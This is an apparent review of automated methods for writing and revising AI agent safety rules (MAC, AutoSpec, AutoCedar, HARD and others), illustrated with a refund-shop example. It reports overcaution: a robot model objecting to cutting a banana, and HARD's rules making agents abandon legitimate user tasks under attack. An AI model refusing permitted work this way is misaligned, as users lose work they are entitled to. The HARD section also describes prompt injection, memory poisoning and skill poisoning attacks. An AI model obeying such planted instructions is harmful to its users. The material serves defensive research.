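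| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, ten rounds of amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Appeal to what a good person would do, one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 rules from images, no amendments | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
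| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, came from a text of almost 300,000 characters. Ten rounds of amendments had made it about 24 times as long, and most of the benefit appeared in adversary mode. In normal mode it gained only two points and scored below a text of 929 characters. The researchers think amendments help because detailed rules leave less to the model's own values. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area works even if the model's ideas of good and bad are reversed. But amendments made Asimov's laws worse in both modes. The 84.3% also probably owes something to luck, because it is the highest of 339 scores on the same questions.

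300,000 characters is roughly 50,000 words, which takes more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Approving the text would take more than one reading, because the 128 rules average over 2,300 characters each and make 8,128 pairs that could overlap or conflict. Sermanet and colleagues report that amended rules tend to drift towards similar general ideas, which makes them harder to tell apart. They advise people to review a constitution carefully before using it, but few people could do this properly with one so long. The model also has to process the whole text whenever it checks an instruction, which slows down the robot. The science-fiction constitution scored two points lower but takes under ten minutes to read, so it looks like a much better choice for anyone who has to approve it.

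A readable rule can still give bad results. In a live trial over video, a model using one of the generated constitutions objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

### MAC: keeping only the edits that help

One way to stop rules from piling up is to accept a change only when it improves the results. Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, built this test into the drafting loop. MAC starts with an empty constitution and works through labelled documents in batches of eight. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

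- The **annotator** applies the current rules to the batch. A matching program then compares its answers with the labels and lists the misses and false alarms.
- The **decision agent** reads these errors and the current rules, chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule, and gives its reasons. Its instructions favour a new rule when misses dominate, removal when false alarms dominate, and an edit when an existing rule draws the line in the wrong place.
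- The **rule proposer** writes exactly one new rule when the decision is to add. The rule has to be short and state both what it covers and what it leaves out. The proposer also sees earlier attempts that failed, so that it does not repeat them.
- The **rule editor** changes one existing rule when the decision is to edit, and keeps the change as small as it can.

The annotator then goes through the same batch again with the changed constitution. MAC accepts the change only if the score is higher than before:

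μ(new constitution) > μ(old constitution)

If it is not, MAC tries again a few times with more random variation in the wording, and keeps the old version if those attempts also fail. It periodically scores the constitution on a separate set of 16 documents, and at the end it returns the version that scored highest.

For most of the experiments, μ is the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

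F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 test can accept rules that a shop would not want. For example, a test set might contain eight refund conversations, four of them unsafe. The current rules block two of the unsafe conversations and none of the safe ones, so precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.67. A draft rule blocks all four unsafe conversations but also two safe ones, so precision falls to 67%, recall rises to 100% and F1 rises to 0.80. MAC would accept the draft even though it turns away half of the honest customers. A shop that cared more about keeping those customers would need a different score.

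Thareja and colleagues tested MAC mainly on finding private information in court documents, medical records and finance-related conversations. This task bears on safety because a missed name or diagnosis could expose someone. They also tested it on tool calling, where a model must break a request into several correct function calls. Typical errors there were arguments of the wrong type, which concern accuracy more than safety. All the errors came from labelled examples rather than adversarial testing, so the results don't show that MAC can close gaps an attacker would look for.

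The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for a 14-billion-parameter model. The competing methods are GEPA and MIPRO, which rewrite a whole prompt as free text, and Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal data.

| Documents | MAC | Better of GEPA and MIPRO | Best version of Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Finance | 45.5 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Healthcare | 26.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

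On tool calling, MAC raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 82% to 87.5%, while GEPA reached 86%.

MAC won most of these comparisons, but there were only 16 test documents of each kind. The paper also tested MAC with example documents added to the prompt. With no examples added, which should be the same set-up as in the table, MAC scored about 16 on healthcare, below both GEPA and MIPRO. The legal score was higher, at about 73. Because scores varied this much between runs, the healthcare result in the table is weak evidence that MAC is better.

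The quality of the rules depended heavily on the model that wrote them. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, tended to add repetitive rules and make poor decisions about edits. Its instructions for proposing rules prohibited copying private details from the documents, but two of the first three rules it produced for finance contain the same example, with a name, an email address and a date. These details may be invented, but someone should check before publishing such a rule. In a variant called MAC+, the researchers trained the small model's agents on records of the 14-billion-parameter model at work, and the small model's score on legal documents rose from 36 to 59.

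### Making a rule mean the same to every reader

A rule can raise a score and still mean different things to different readers. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) apply a remedy from law, where agencies and legislatures rewrite vague statutes. They adapted 56 rules from an older version of Anthropic's constitution and had a judge model decide whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied with each rule. The model judged every answer twelve times, each time with a different instruction for reading the rule, such as to follow the ordinary meaning of its words or to serve its purpose.

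They measured disagreement among the twelve readings by entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here *y* is a verdict, yes or no, and *p(y)* is the share of readings with that verdict. *D* is 0 if all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if they split evenly.

The researchers picked the five rules with the most disagreement and rewrote each one in rounds. In each round, a smaller model received the rule and three hard scenarios, on which the twelve readings had split eight to four or more evenly, and wrote ten revisions. The researchers prompted it to keep the rule's core intent, define exceptions where needed, and make the rule generally applicable across scenarios. The judge tried each revision on a larger set of hard scenarios, and the one with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped when a round lowered the average by less than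 0.01, or after ten rounds.

Judgments did become more consistent, including on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, but the rewriting often changed what the rules meant. Seven people compared the original rules with the new versions, and for four of the five rules, no majority thought the meaning had been kept. The worst rewrite turned a rule to minimise long-term risks for humanity into one requiring every response to include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". The model had probably picked this up from one of the sample conversations, despite the instruction to avoid scenario-specific wording. Readers agree when they apply such a rule because hardly any response contains a song, and they can easily see that it doesn't. A rule that forbade the shop's agent to issue any refunds would produce just as much agreement.

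A second method worked better. He and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement among the readings and another for staying close to the original text:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average D) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

The edit distance measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five rules started with average entropies between 0.27 and 0.41. The best rewrites from this method cut these to below 0.10, and most human reviewers agreed that the rewrites kept the meaning.

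Even these rewrites changed more than they might seem to. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the rewrite only forbids promoting or condoning them. The new rule is much easier to judge, because a pasta recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but readers can argue about whether it opposes torture. The new rule also requires less, since a response could describe torture neutrally and comply. Someone has to decide whether the original was meant to require more, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments do not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

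They also left the rules unchanged and told the judges how to read them. Five different models judged the same conversations, first without guidance and then with each of the twelve reading instructions. On a rule about equal treatment, average entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the models were told to treat anything the rule did not list as deliberately left out. On a rule about human control, some instructions reduced disagreement and others slightly increased it. The shop could add a reading instruction such as "All limits apply to the whole order", which would settle the meaning of "up to $200" and of any similar limit it adds later.

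## Deriving logical rules from labelled records

Rules written as logical conditions avoid the disagreements that He and colleagues measured, and software can search for them systematically. People label records of past runs as safe or unsafe, and a program looks for a condition that holds in the unsafe records but not in the safe ones. Two older techniques, counterexample-guided synthesis and inductive logic programming, make the search practical. *AutoSpec* combines them to revise the safety rules of AI agents.

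### Propose, check and try again

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a candidate program or rule, and a checker looks for a counterexample, which is a case the candidate gets wrong. The next candidate must handle this counterexample and all earlier ones correctly. The process ends when the checker finds no more. The learner is usually a logic solver, although some newer systems use a language model. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, traces the main ideas to a paper he and four colleagues published in 2006.

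Suppose the shop wants a rule of the form "block a payment if *X* is more than *T* dollars". The search could go like this:

1. The learner proposes to block any single payment above $200. The checker returns the payments of $200, $200 and $100 on one order, which this rule lets through.
2. The learner now has to block at least one of those payments and still allow an ordinary refund of $200. No limit on single payments can do both, because a limit that allows $200 also allows $100. The learner switches to the total paid in one conversation. The checker returns $150 today and $150 tomorrow.
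3. The learner switches to the total on the order. The checker finds no counterexample, and the search stops.

In step 2, one failed test ruled out every possible limit on single payments. The method is efficient because, according to Solar-Lezama, a counterexample eliminates every candidate that would fail on the same case, including the one just rejected. The method does badly when each wrong candidate fails on only a few cases. His example is a search for a constant *c* such that *x* never equals *y* + *c*. No such constant exists, but some constant works for any finite list of pairs (*x*, *y*), so the learner can always propose another. Similarly, a safety rule with one rare loophole is hard to correct because the checker has to find exactly the right case.

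The result is only as good as the checker. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes a checker that has a formal specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct, and always gives correct answers. Some such checkers can prove a candidate right for every possible input. The search is certain to end if the number of candidates is finite, but may run forever otherwise.

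The shop has no formal specification of which refunds are unsafe, since that would already be the rule it is looking for. It has only labelled records, so "no counterexample" means that no record contradicts the rule. The search above would stop at step 3 even if no record involved store credit. The records also have to include harmless cases, which adversarial testing rarely supplies. If they contained only failures, a learner could propose blocking every refund, and no record would contradict that rule.

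### Finding the simplest condition

Inductive logic programming can serve as the learner. It works with predicates, which are statements that are true or false of something, such as "this order has a supervisor's approval". In *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) define the task by three inputs: background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻. The program looks for a set of logical rules *H* that, together with *B*, implies as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. In safety work, the unsafe records are the positive examples because the rule should fire on them.

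The shop might have these four records:

| Order | Total above $200 | Approved | Customer angry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | unsafe |
| B | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| C | yes | yes | yes | safe |
| D | no | no | yes | safe |

No single predicate separates the unsafe orders from the safe ones, and only one pair does:

unsafe(order) ← total_above_200(order) ∧ ¬approved(order)

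Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Longer conditions could also fit the records. These programs usually choose the shortest one, which gives some protection against overfitting but can't make up for missing records. If order B were missing and the customer on order D were calm, "angry and not approved" would fit just as well and be equally short. The program would then have no basis for choosing the right rule, and the wrong one would let every calm customer through.

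Cropper and Dumančić note that the method often needs few examples, sometimes only one. This suits adversarial testing, which may turn up only a handful of failures of one kind. However, the search is difficult because of its size. A rule can require, exclude or ignore each predicate, so 24 predicates allow 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, conditions for a single rule. Users therefore restrict the search in advance, for example by declaring which predicates may appear and how often. The search takes too long if the restrictions are too loose and may miss the right rule if they are too tight. Cropper and Dumančić consider this one of the main reasons the method is not more widely used.

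### How AutoSpec revises a rule

AutoSpec starts with traces labelled safe or unsafe, a library of predicates, and rules that an expert has written in AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues. Each predicate is a small program that checks one step of a trace. One checks whether a command destroys files, and another checks whether a robot is close to a hazard such as a stove. *AutoSpec* describes one library for agents that run code and another for household robots, each with 16 to 24 predicates. If any rule fires on any step, AutoSpec classifies the whole trace as unsafe.

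Each round begins with the current rules' mistakes. An unsafe trace that got through shows that the rules are too narrow, and a safe trace that they flagged shows that they are too broad. AutoSpec passes both kinds to ILASP, an existing program for inductive logic programming, with the missed traces as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones. ILASP returns the smallest combination of predicates that covers all the missed traces and none of the false alarms. This combination does not go straight into the policy. It tells AutoSpec which predicates are worth trying in one of four edits:

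| Edit | Effect | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AddConjunct | Adds a condition, so the rule fires less often | "Block refunds" becomes "Block refunds that take the order above $200" |
| AddException | Adds an exception, so the rule fires less often | "...unless a supervisor has approved the total" |
| AddDisjunct | Adds a separate rule for cases that the others miss | "Also block store credit that takes the order above $200" |
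| Relax | Drops a condition, so the rule fires more often | Delete "if the customer is angry" |

Because a fix for a missed danger can cause new false alarms, AutoSpec also tries several edits at once. It runs every candidate on the labelled traces and ranks the candidates by F1, the score that MAC used too. In terms of counts, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe traces caught, FP the number of safe traces flagged, and FN the number of unsafe traces missed. Safe traces that the rules correctly leave alone do not affect the score. If candidates tie on F1, the one with higher precision wins, then the one with fewer unresolved mistakes, then the one with fewer rules. A candidate with ten extra rules therefore beats a simpler one if its F1 is higher by 0.001. The ranking does little to keep a policy short.

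The search stops when F1 reaches a target, no mistakes remain, no candidate improves on the current rules, or the round limit is reached. AutoSpec accepts only improvements, so the score on the labelled traces cannot fall. Unlike the textbook method, it can stop with some counterexamples unresolved, which is sensible when some labels may be wrong.

Bad labels are likely in practice. *AutoSpec* proposes to collect labels from users who approve or reject an agent's actions, and a user who approves everything out of habit would mark dangerous actions as safe. In the experiments, people instead labelled the traces by hand.

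### The network-call example

The paper illustrates the process with 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces and a starting rule that blocks every network call. In the first round, this rule flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a tool for downloading software. AutoSpec adds package managers as an exception, and precision rises to 0.75. In the second round, it finds an unsafe script that the rule misses. The script sends login credentials to an outside computer through a separate process, which the predicate for network calls does not detect. AutoSpec adds a rule for reading credentials and contacting an external host. The result is

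r(e) = (net_call(e) ∧ ¬pkg_mgr(e)) ∨ (rd_cred(e) ∧ ext_host(e))

where *e* is one step of a trace and ∨ means "or".

The other scores follow from the counts if the exception clears all nine false alarms and hides no unsafe traces, and if the new rule adds no false alarms. The rule catches nine unsafe traces and misses one. A precision of 0.75 then means that nine of the twelve flagged traces are unsafe, so three safe traces are still flagged after the first round.

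| Rules | Unsafe caught | Safe flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 of 10 | 12 of 15 | 43% | 90% | 0.58 |
| After round 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 75% | 90% | 0.82 |
| After round 2 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 15 | 77% | 100% | 0.87 |

The paper calls the outcome a precise rule, but on these counts it still blocks a fifth of the safe scripts.

The last row also depends on a rule that cannot work as written. AutoSpec's rules fire on single steps, so "reads credentials and contacts an external host" fires only if one step does both, and the script in the example does them at different steps. The rule would never fire on the trace that prompted it, recall would stay at 90%, and AutoSpec would reject the edit because F1 had not improved. A predicate such as "this session has already read credentials" would fix the problem. AutoSpec allows predicates to take account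 of earlier steps, but someone has to write them. The shop would also need such a predicate to look up an order's running total.

In another of the paper's examples, a rule blocks commands that destroy files, and AutoSpec adds an exception for temporary files. Because the rule doesn't cover `shutil.rmtree`, a Python command that deletes a whole folder, AutoSpec then adds a separate rule against it. The exception applies only to the original rule, so the new rule blocks a program that uses `shutil.rmtree` to clear a temporary folder. AutoSpec would correct this only if someone had labelled a trace of such a program as safe.

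### What the experiments measured

The experiments used 291 traces. Of these, 191 came from the code domain, with 100 safe and 91 unsafe. The unsafe code traces came from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code covering 25 categories. The other 100 traces came from simulated household robots, and 52 of them were unsafe.

*AutoSpec* compares the system with four alternatives: the expert's unrevised rules, a language model that classifies traces after seeing five examples of each kind, AutoSpec without logic programming, and random edits. The version without logic programming ranks predicates by simple statistics on how many cases they cover.

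| Method | Code: false alarms / missed | Code: F1 | Robots: false alarms / missed | Robots: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 31 / 1 | 0.698 | 0 / 35 | 0.493 |
| Language model | 0 / 12 | 0.813 | 9 / 4 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without logic programming | 0 / 26 | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 |
| Random edits | 32 / 1 | 0.692 | 0 / 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec | 2 / 0 | 0.980 | 4 / 3 | 0.933 |

The expert rules blocked far too much code and missed two-thirds of the robots' dangerous actions. AutoSpec improved both, but added four new false alarms for the robots. Its search took only about 20 seconds for code and 12 for robots on a laptop.

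These scores are excellent, but it is doubtful that they come from a held-out set. According to the protocol, the researchers refined the rules on one part of the data and tested them on another. Yet the robot results cover all 52 unsafe traces in that dataset, which would leave none for a separate refinement set. AutoSpec's scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are also identical to the paper's final scores on the refinement data. The robot score, at least, probably measures how well the rules fit the traces used to refine them.

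The code figures are also slightly inconsistent. The results for the other methods imply a test with 38 unsafe traces. If AutoSpec caught all 38 and raised two false alarms, its precision would be 38/40, or 0.95, and its F1 would be 0.974. The paper reports 0.960 and 0.980, which would fit 48 unsafe traces. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that the researchers may have scored AutoSpec and the other methods on different data.

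The code test was probably easier than real use as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe traces from prompts that asked for harmless operations resembling the dangerous ones but not triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so the prompts made safe and unsafe traces easier to separate, although the expert rules still flagged 31 of the safe ones. Real programs, by contrast, often delete files or go online for good reasons. The code traces also averaged only 1.4 steps, so they barely test dangers that build up over several actions.

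Logic programming seems to help, though less than the paper's headline claim of up to 4.8 times the F1 suggests. That figure compares F1 scores of 0.980 and 0.203 in a test that used the refinement data and started from a rule that never fires. In the main comparison, which started from the expert rules, logic programming roughly doubled F1 for code and raised it by 40% for robots.

Without logic programming, AutoSpec scored an F1 of 0.480 on code, well below the 0.698 of the expert rules it started from. The paper attributes this to overfitting. In its account, the search reached perfect precision on its seed data (the part used for refinement) and then did worse on new traces. But recall was 0.316 and F1 was 0.480 on both the seed data and the test traces, so performance did not drop. AutoSpec also accepts an edit only if it improves the score on the seed data, so the expert rules must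 have scored no more than 0.480 there, although they scored 0.698 on the test traces. Two samples of the same data could differ that much, but a reporting mistake seems more likely.

Combining edits also mattered. When AutoSpec could make only one edit at a time, its F1 score on code reached just 0.72 after ten rounds.

### New tasks and practitioners' ratings

A separate transfer test is better evidence that the rules generalise. The researchers learned rules from a random 70% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 30%. F1 fell from 0.973 on the learning part to 0.957 on the test part for code, and from 0.889 to 0.842 for robots.

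The robot rules may block too many safe traces, a problem that is not visible from F1 alone. On the test part, their precision was 0.800 and their recall 0.889. With 30 traces, this most likely means they caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and blocked 4 of 12 safe ones. A robot that refused a third of its harmless tasks would be frustrating to use. Twelve safe traces are too few for a reliable estimate, but the blocking rate was much lower in the main results, at 4 of 48.

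The random split also made the test traces similar to those AutoSpec had learned from. RedCode-Exec supplied up to four traces per risk category. If a category has four, and each has a 70% chance of being assigned to the learning set, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the other three traces in a test trace's category is in that set. The result therefore applies to new examples of risk categories that were already in the learning set.

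The paper also reports a small study of whether people can work with the rules. Ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems, looked at four traces. For each trace, they saw the correct label and the explanations from AutoSpec and the language model, and they rated both methods from 1 to 5.

| Question | AutoSpec | Language model |
|---|---|---|
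| How easy is the decision to understand? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy is the method to improve? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two equal in the other 19. They liked being able to see which predicate had fired and to suggest an exact change, but doubted that a new prompt would reliably correct the language model.

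I expect most reviewers would agree that a short logical rule is easier to inspect than a classifier. But the participants had the correct answer and were asked to rate explanations rather than find mistakes. The credentials rule in the network-call example is easy to read but does not work. The study also left out the expert's original rules and any plain-language rules, so it cannot help the shop choose between a logical rule and a plain-language one.

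### When the right predicate is missing

A search can only combine the predicates in its library. If two traces have the same predicate values at every step, every rule built from those predicates gives both the same verdict:

if p(eᵢ) = p(e′ᵢ) for every predicate p and every step i, then r(τ) = r(τ′) for every rule r

Here eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the steps of the traces τ and τ′. If one trace is safe and the other unsafe, every rule misclassifies one of them, no matter how long the search runs.

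Suppose the shop's library covers only the amount of each payment and whether a supervisor approved it. One customer gets $150 back on each of two orders, which is allowed. Another gets $150 back twice on the same order, which breaks the limit. Described with this library, both traces are two unapproved payments of $150. More examples would not help distinguish them, but a predicate for the order's total would.

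Cropper and Dumančić give a simpler case, in which a program has to learn how to find the last letter of a word. It can do this with predicates for the first letter, the rest of the word and an empty word. If the user leaves out "the rest of the word", most systems can't express the solution, because they can use only the predicates they receive. Irrelevant predicates enlarge the search and make the results worse, so adding every predicate anyone can think of doesn't solve the problem.

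Language models may be able to supply some of the missing predicates. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine types of poker hand. It disguised the hands as trains, with cards as cars and suits as shapes, so that the models could not rely on knowing poker. The system started with three basic predicates and had to find the exact rule for each type. When the cards had no fixed order, logic programming alone found none of the nine rules. When a language model invented extra predicates, the success rate averaged 58% across seven models. It rose to 73% when the model criticised its own predicates, and to 80% when a logic program instead ran them on examples and returned the results to the model for correction.

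Poker is a favourable case because its categories have exact definitions and the record of a hand contains every relevant fact. If the shop's log has no order numbers, a model can still invent a predicate called `same_order`, but no program can compute it from the log. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the idea that language models solve this problem as a research programme rather than a completed result. It also warns that a formal check can show that a new predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it matches anything in the world.

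AutoSpec relies on people to write its library of predicates. The AutoSpec paper argues that the mistakes remaining at the end of a search show where a new predicate would help. This helps with dangers that someone has already labelled. The shop, for example, would see that AutoSpec keeps misclassifying the two $150 refunds and could ask how they differ from the harmless pair. However, a remaining mistake can also come from a wrong label or a search that stopped too early. A danger that nobody has labelled produces no such mistake, so AutoSpec can reach a perfect score without covering it. Similarly, POLARIS cannot test for a danger that the policy doesn't mention.

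## Having a language model write executable rules

The experiment with poker hands suggests that a language model can write conditions that a fixed library lacks. At the shop, it could write the function that totals an order's refunds.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can repeat an error it has already corrected. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a logic solver rules out every candidate that fails on an earlier counterexample. A language model only has those counterexamples in its prompt, so its next draft can still fail on them.

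### Checking every draft against the full target

AutoCedar, the system they built, writes policies in Cedar. It starts from written requirements instead of failed tests, but its way of checking drafts would suit either. Before a model drafts the policy, AutoCedar sets a target made of floors and ceilings. A floor describes requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling describes the most that it may allow. The shop's target might have two floors: allow refunds that keep the order's total at or below $200, and allow refunds that a supervisor has approved. The ceiling would be to allow nothing else. A draft passes if

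L ⊆ P ⊆ U

where *L* is the set of requests in the floors, *P* is the set that the draft allows, and *U* is the set that the ceiling permits. Cedar's analysis software checks this for every possible request, and if a draft fails, it returns a request that the draft decides wrongly. AutoCedar sends that request back to the model and says whether to tighten or loosen the policy.

Suppose the order record holds a running total. The drafts might go like this:

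| Draft | Problem | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow payments up to $200, and any approved payment | A second $200 on the same order gets through | Tighten |
| 2. Allow payments that keep the order's total at or below $200 | An approved refund of $500 fails | Loosen |
| 3. Allow payments up to $200, and any approved payment | A second $200 gets through again | Tighten |
| 4. Allow payments that keep the total at or below $200, and any approved payment | None | Accept |

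Draft 3 fixes the approved refund by reverting to draft 1. A checker that tried only the latest counterexample would accept it. AutoCedar checks every draft against all the floors and ceilings, so it catches draft 1's error again. It also keeps a history and alerts the model when it is repeating itself. After 20 failed attempts (the default), AutoCedar returns no policy.

Vatsa and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps on 100 tasks that came with a target. With a single attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a passing policy for 84 or 85 tasks, depending on whether it saw the target. The total rose to 94 with repeated attempts and the checker's raw output, and to 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback.

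A policy can pass every check and still be wrong if its target is wrong. In another test, AutoCedar had to work out the target itself for 200 cases whose correct policies the researchers had compiled separately. Its policy matched the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Of the other 22 runs, three did not finish and 19 produced policies that passed every check against a faulty target. In 17 of those 19, a floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied.

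The same danger applies to new conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a musician lets her bandmates download her album. If the model invents a "role" for each user and allows anyone whose role is "band member", members of other bands can download it too. Later checks can't find this mistake because they all use the same vocabulary. AutoCedar therefore has a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approve each new term before the model uses it. At the shop, the reviewer would need to notice if the model had defined "total refunded" per conversation when the limit is per order.

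Vague terms can cause a policy to decide many requests incorrectly. One test compared AutoCedar with a policy that the model wrote directly, using 208 access requests from the requirements for iTrust, a healthcare system. The directly written policy used broad terms that could express 189 of the requests, but it decided only 51 correctly. AutoCedar's terms could express 181, and it decided 179 correctly.

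### Showing the model groups of errors

The form of a counterexample matters too. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) studied this with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. A language model had to infer a pattern from labelled strings. A program then compared the model's answer with the correct pattern and returned strings that only one of them matched.

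Because a list of such strings can be long and repetitive, the researchers also tried clustered counterexamples, each of which stands for many strings with the same fault. For example, `S[0-9]#run` stands for the ten strings from `S0#run` to `S9#run`. The table shows how often the model found the right pattern. Nesting depth is the number of repetitions nested inside one another. The extended patterns use a richer notation.

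| Patterns | Nesting depth | Separate counterexamples | Clustered counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Simple | 2 | 47.6% | 85.7% |
| Simple | 3 | 52.4% | 76.2% |
| Extended | 1 | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| Extended | 2 | 61.1% | 77.8% |

Each row covers about 20 patterns, each run once, so a single pattern changes a result by around five points. The gain of four or five points on the easier extended patterns could easily be chance, but the gain of 38 points probably isn't.

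The paper's headline figures are larger, but they compare the whole system with a model that received no counterexamples, so they do not measure the effect of clustering alone. Success rose from 3.2% to 38.1% on the hardest simple patterns and from 38.9% to 74.1% on the hardest extended ones.

The full system includes a repair loop, which tests each proposed pattern on all the counterexamples so far and sends any mistakes back to the model. Liu and colleagues added it because the model often proposed patterns that contradicted examples already in its prompt. Without the loop, the success rate on simple patterns of depth 2 fell from 85.7% to 66.7%. This supports checking every draft against everything, as AutoCedar does.

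The shop could also describe its failures as a cluster, such as "any payments on one order that total more than $200 without approval". Liu and colleagues' program could compute its clusters exactly because it had the correct answer, but the shop has only a few failed tests, so someone has to decide whether every case in the cluster is unsafe.

### HARD: sending each failure to the right component

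Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, describe HARD, which rewrites an agent's defences after successful attacks. It can change two components. One is a set of plain-language instructions that the model reads. The other, which they call the gate, is a guardrail that blocks tool calls matching certain text patterns. HARD works in rounds:

1. It runs the agent on a set of attacks and collects the traces.
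2. It selects the failures.
3. A language model, the router, reads each failure and assigns it to the instructions or the gate.
4. Another language model rewrites the instructions, and a third adds rules to the gate. Each works through its failures in batches of eight.
5. The agent runs with the new defences in the next round.

The formula for step 2 covers both safety and usefulness:

F = { τ : J_safe(τ) < δ_s or J_util(τ) < δ_u }

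A trace counts as a failure if its safety or usefulness score is below a threshold. In the experiments, however, HARD selected exactly the traces in which the attack succeeded. If a new rule stopped an attack by making the agent abandon the user's legitimate task, HARD would therefore not count this as a failure in the next round.

In step 3, the router sends a failure to the gate only if the trace contains a dangerous tool call and a pattern could catch that kind of call without blocking many safe ones. Failures about intent, authority or trust go to the instructions. So do failures the router would send to the gate with confidence below 0.55. The shop's split refund would probably go to the instructions, because no single payment in it looks dangerous.

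HARD's prompts are designed to prevent overfitting. The model that rewrites the instructions must find the smallest set of general principles that explains all the failures, and must try to broaden an existing rule before adding a new one. It should name the ability the attacker abused, such as gaining extra privileges, but not the specific method. It should also require permission or consent for risky actions instead of banning them. The prompt forbids copying file names or task wording, and giving empty advice such as "be careful".

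The model that writes gate rules first has to find the one call that did the harm and the part of it that was dangerous. If there is no such call, it should write no rule. Before finishing a rule, it has to check whether the rule would match a harmless task.

These are only requests to a model, and neither the published algorithm nor the paper's description of the implementation includes a step that rejects a worse revision. Each update takes effect immediately, and the next batch builds on it. MAC and AutoSpec, by contrast, keep a change only if it raises the score.

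One of the paper's experiments shows why this matters. When GPT-5.5 did the routing and rewriting, the success rate of attacks through the agent's memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed during those attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks when not under attack, so testing only those tasks would have missed the problem. Comparing each version with the previous one on tasks under attack would have revealed it.

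### HARD's results

Ruan and colleagues tested HARD against four threats:

- **Direct injection**: the user asks for something harmful.
- **Indirect injection**: an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other content that the agent reads.
- **Memory poisoning**: the agent's stored notes contain false information or instructions.
- **Skill poisoning**: an add-on that the agent uses contains hidden instructions or code.

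They split the tasks for each threat in half, wrote the rules from one half and tested them on the other. The held-out halves had 52 to 83 tasks each. The attacked agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and GLM-5.2 did the routing and rewriting.

The paper gives two sets of results for the full version of HARD. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Its columns for no defence and for handcrafted defences come from the paper's main results table.

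| Threat | No defence | Three handcrafted defences | HARD, results table | HARD, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 36.1–66.3% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2–24.4% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 63.9% | 36.5–57.3% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Skill poisoning | 60.5% | 39.5–54.3% | 7.4% | 10.2% |

The paper's text gives a range of 13–66% for the handcrafted defences. The text's figures for HARD fit averages over four runs, while most of the table's figures for HARD fit a single run. For skill poisoning, the text's 10.2% is 33 of 324 attacks (four runs of 81), and the table's 7.4% is 6 of 81. The paper describes the results as averages over four runs in one place and as a single run in another. HARD did much better than the handcrafted defences on either set of figures.

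The paper reports that the agent with HARD still completed 91.9–95.0% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. It acknowledges that 25 such tasks are too few to detect a small drop in the completion rate.

HARD's effect on how many of users' tasks the agent completed under attack depended on the type of attack. The completion rate rose from 57.8% to 85.9% with memory poisoning and from 49.3% to 95.1% with skill poisoning. With indirect injection, it fell from 24.2% to 17.8%, and to 6.7% when HARD rewrote only the instructions. The paper attributes this result to the difficulty of the tasks. That explains the low completion rate without a defence, but not why the rate fell further with one. The new instructions probably made the agent give up on some legitimate work.

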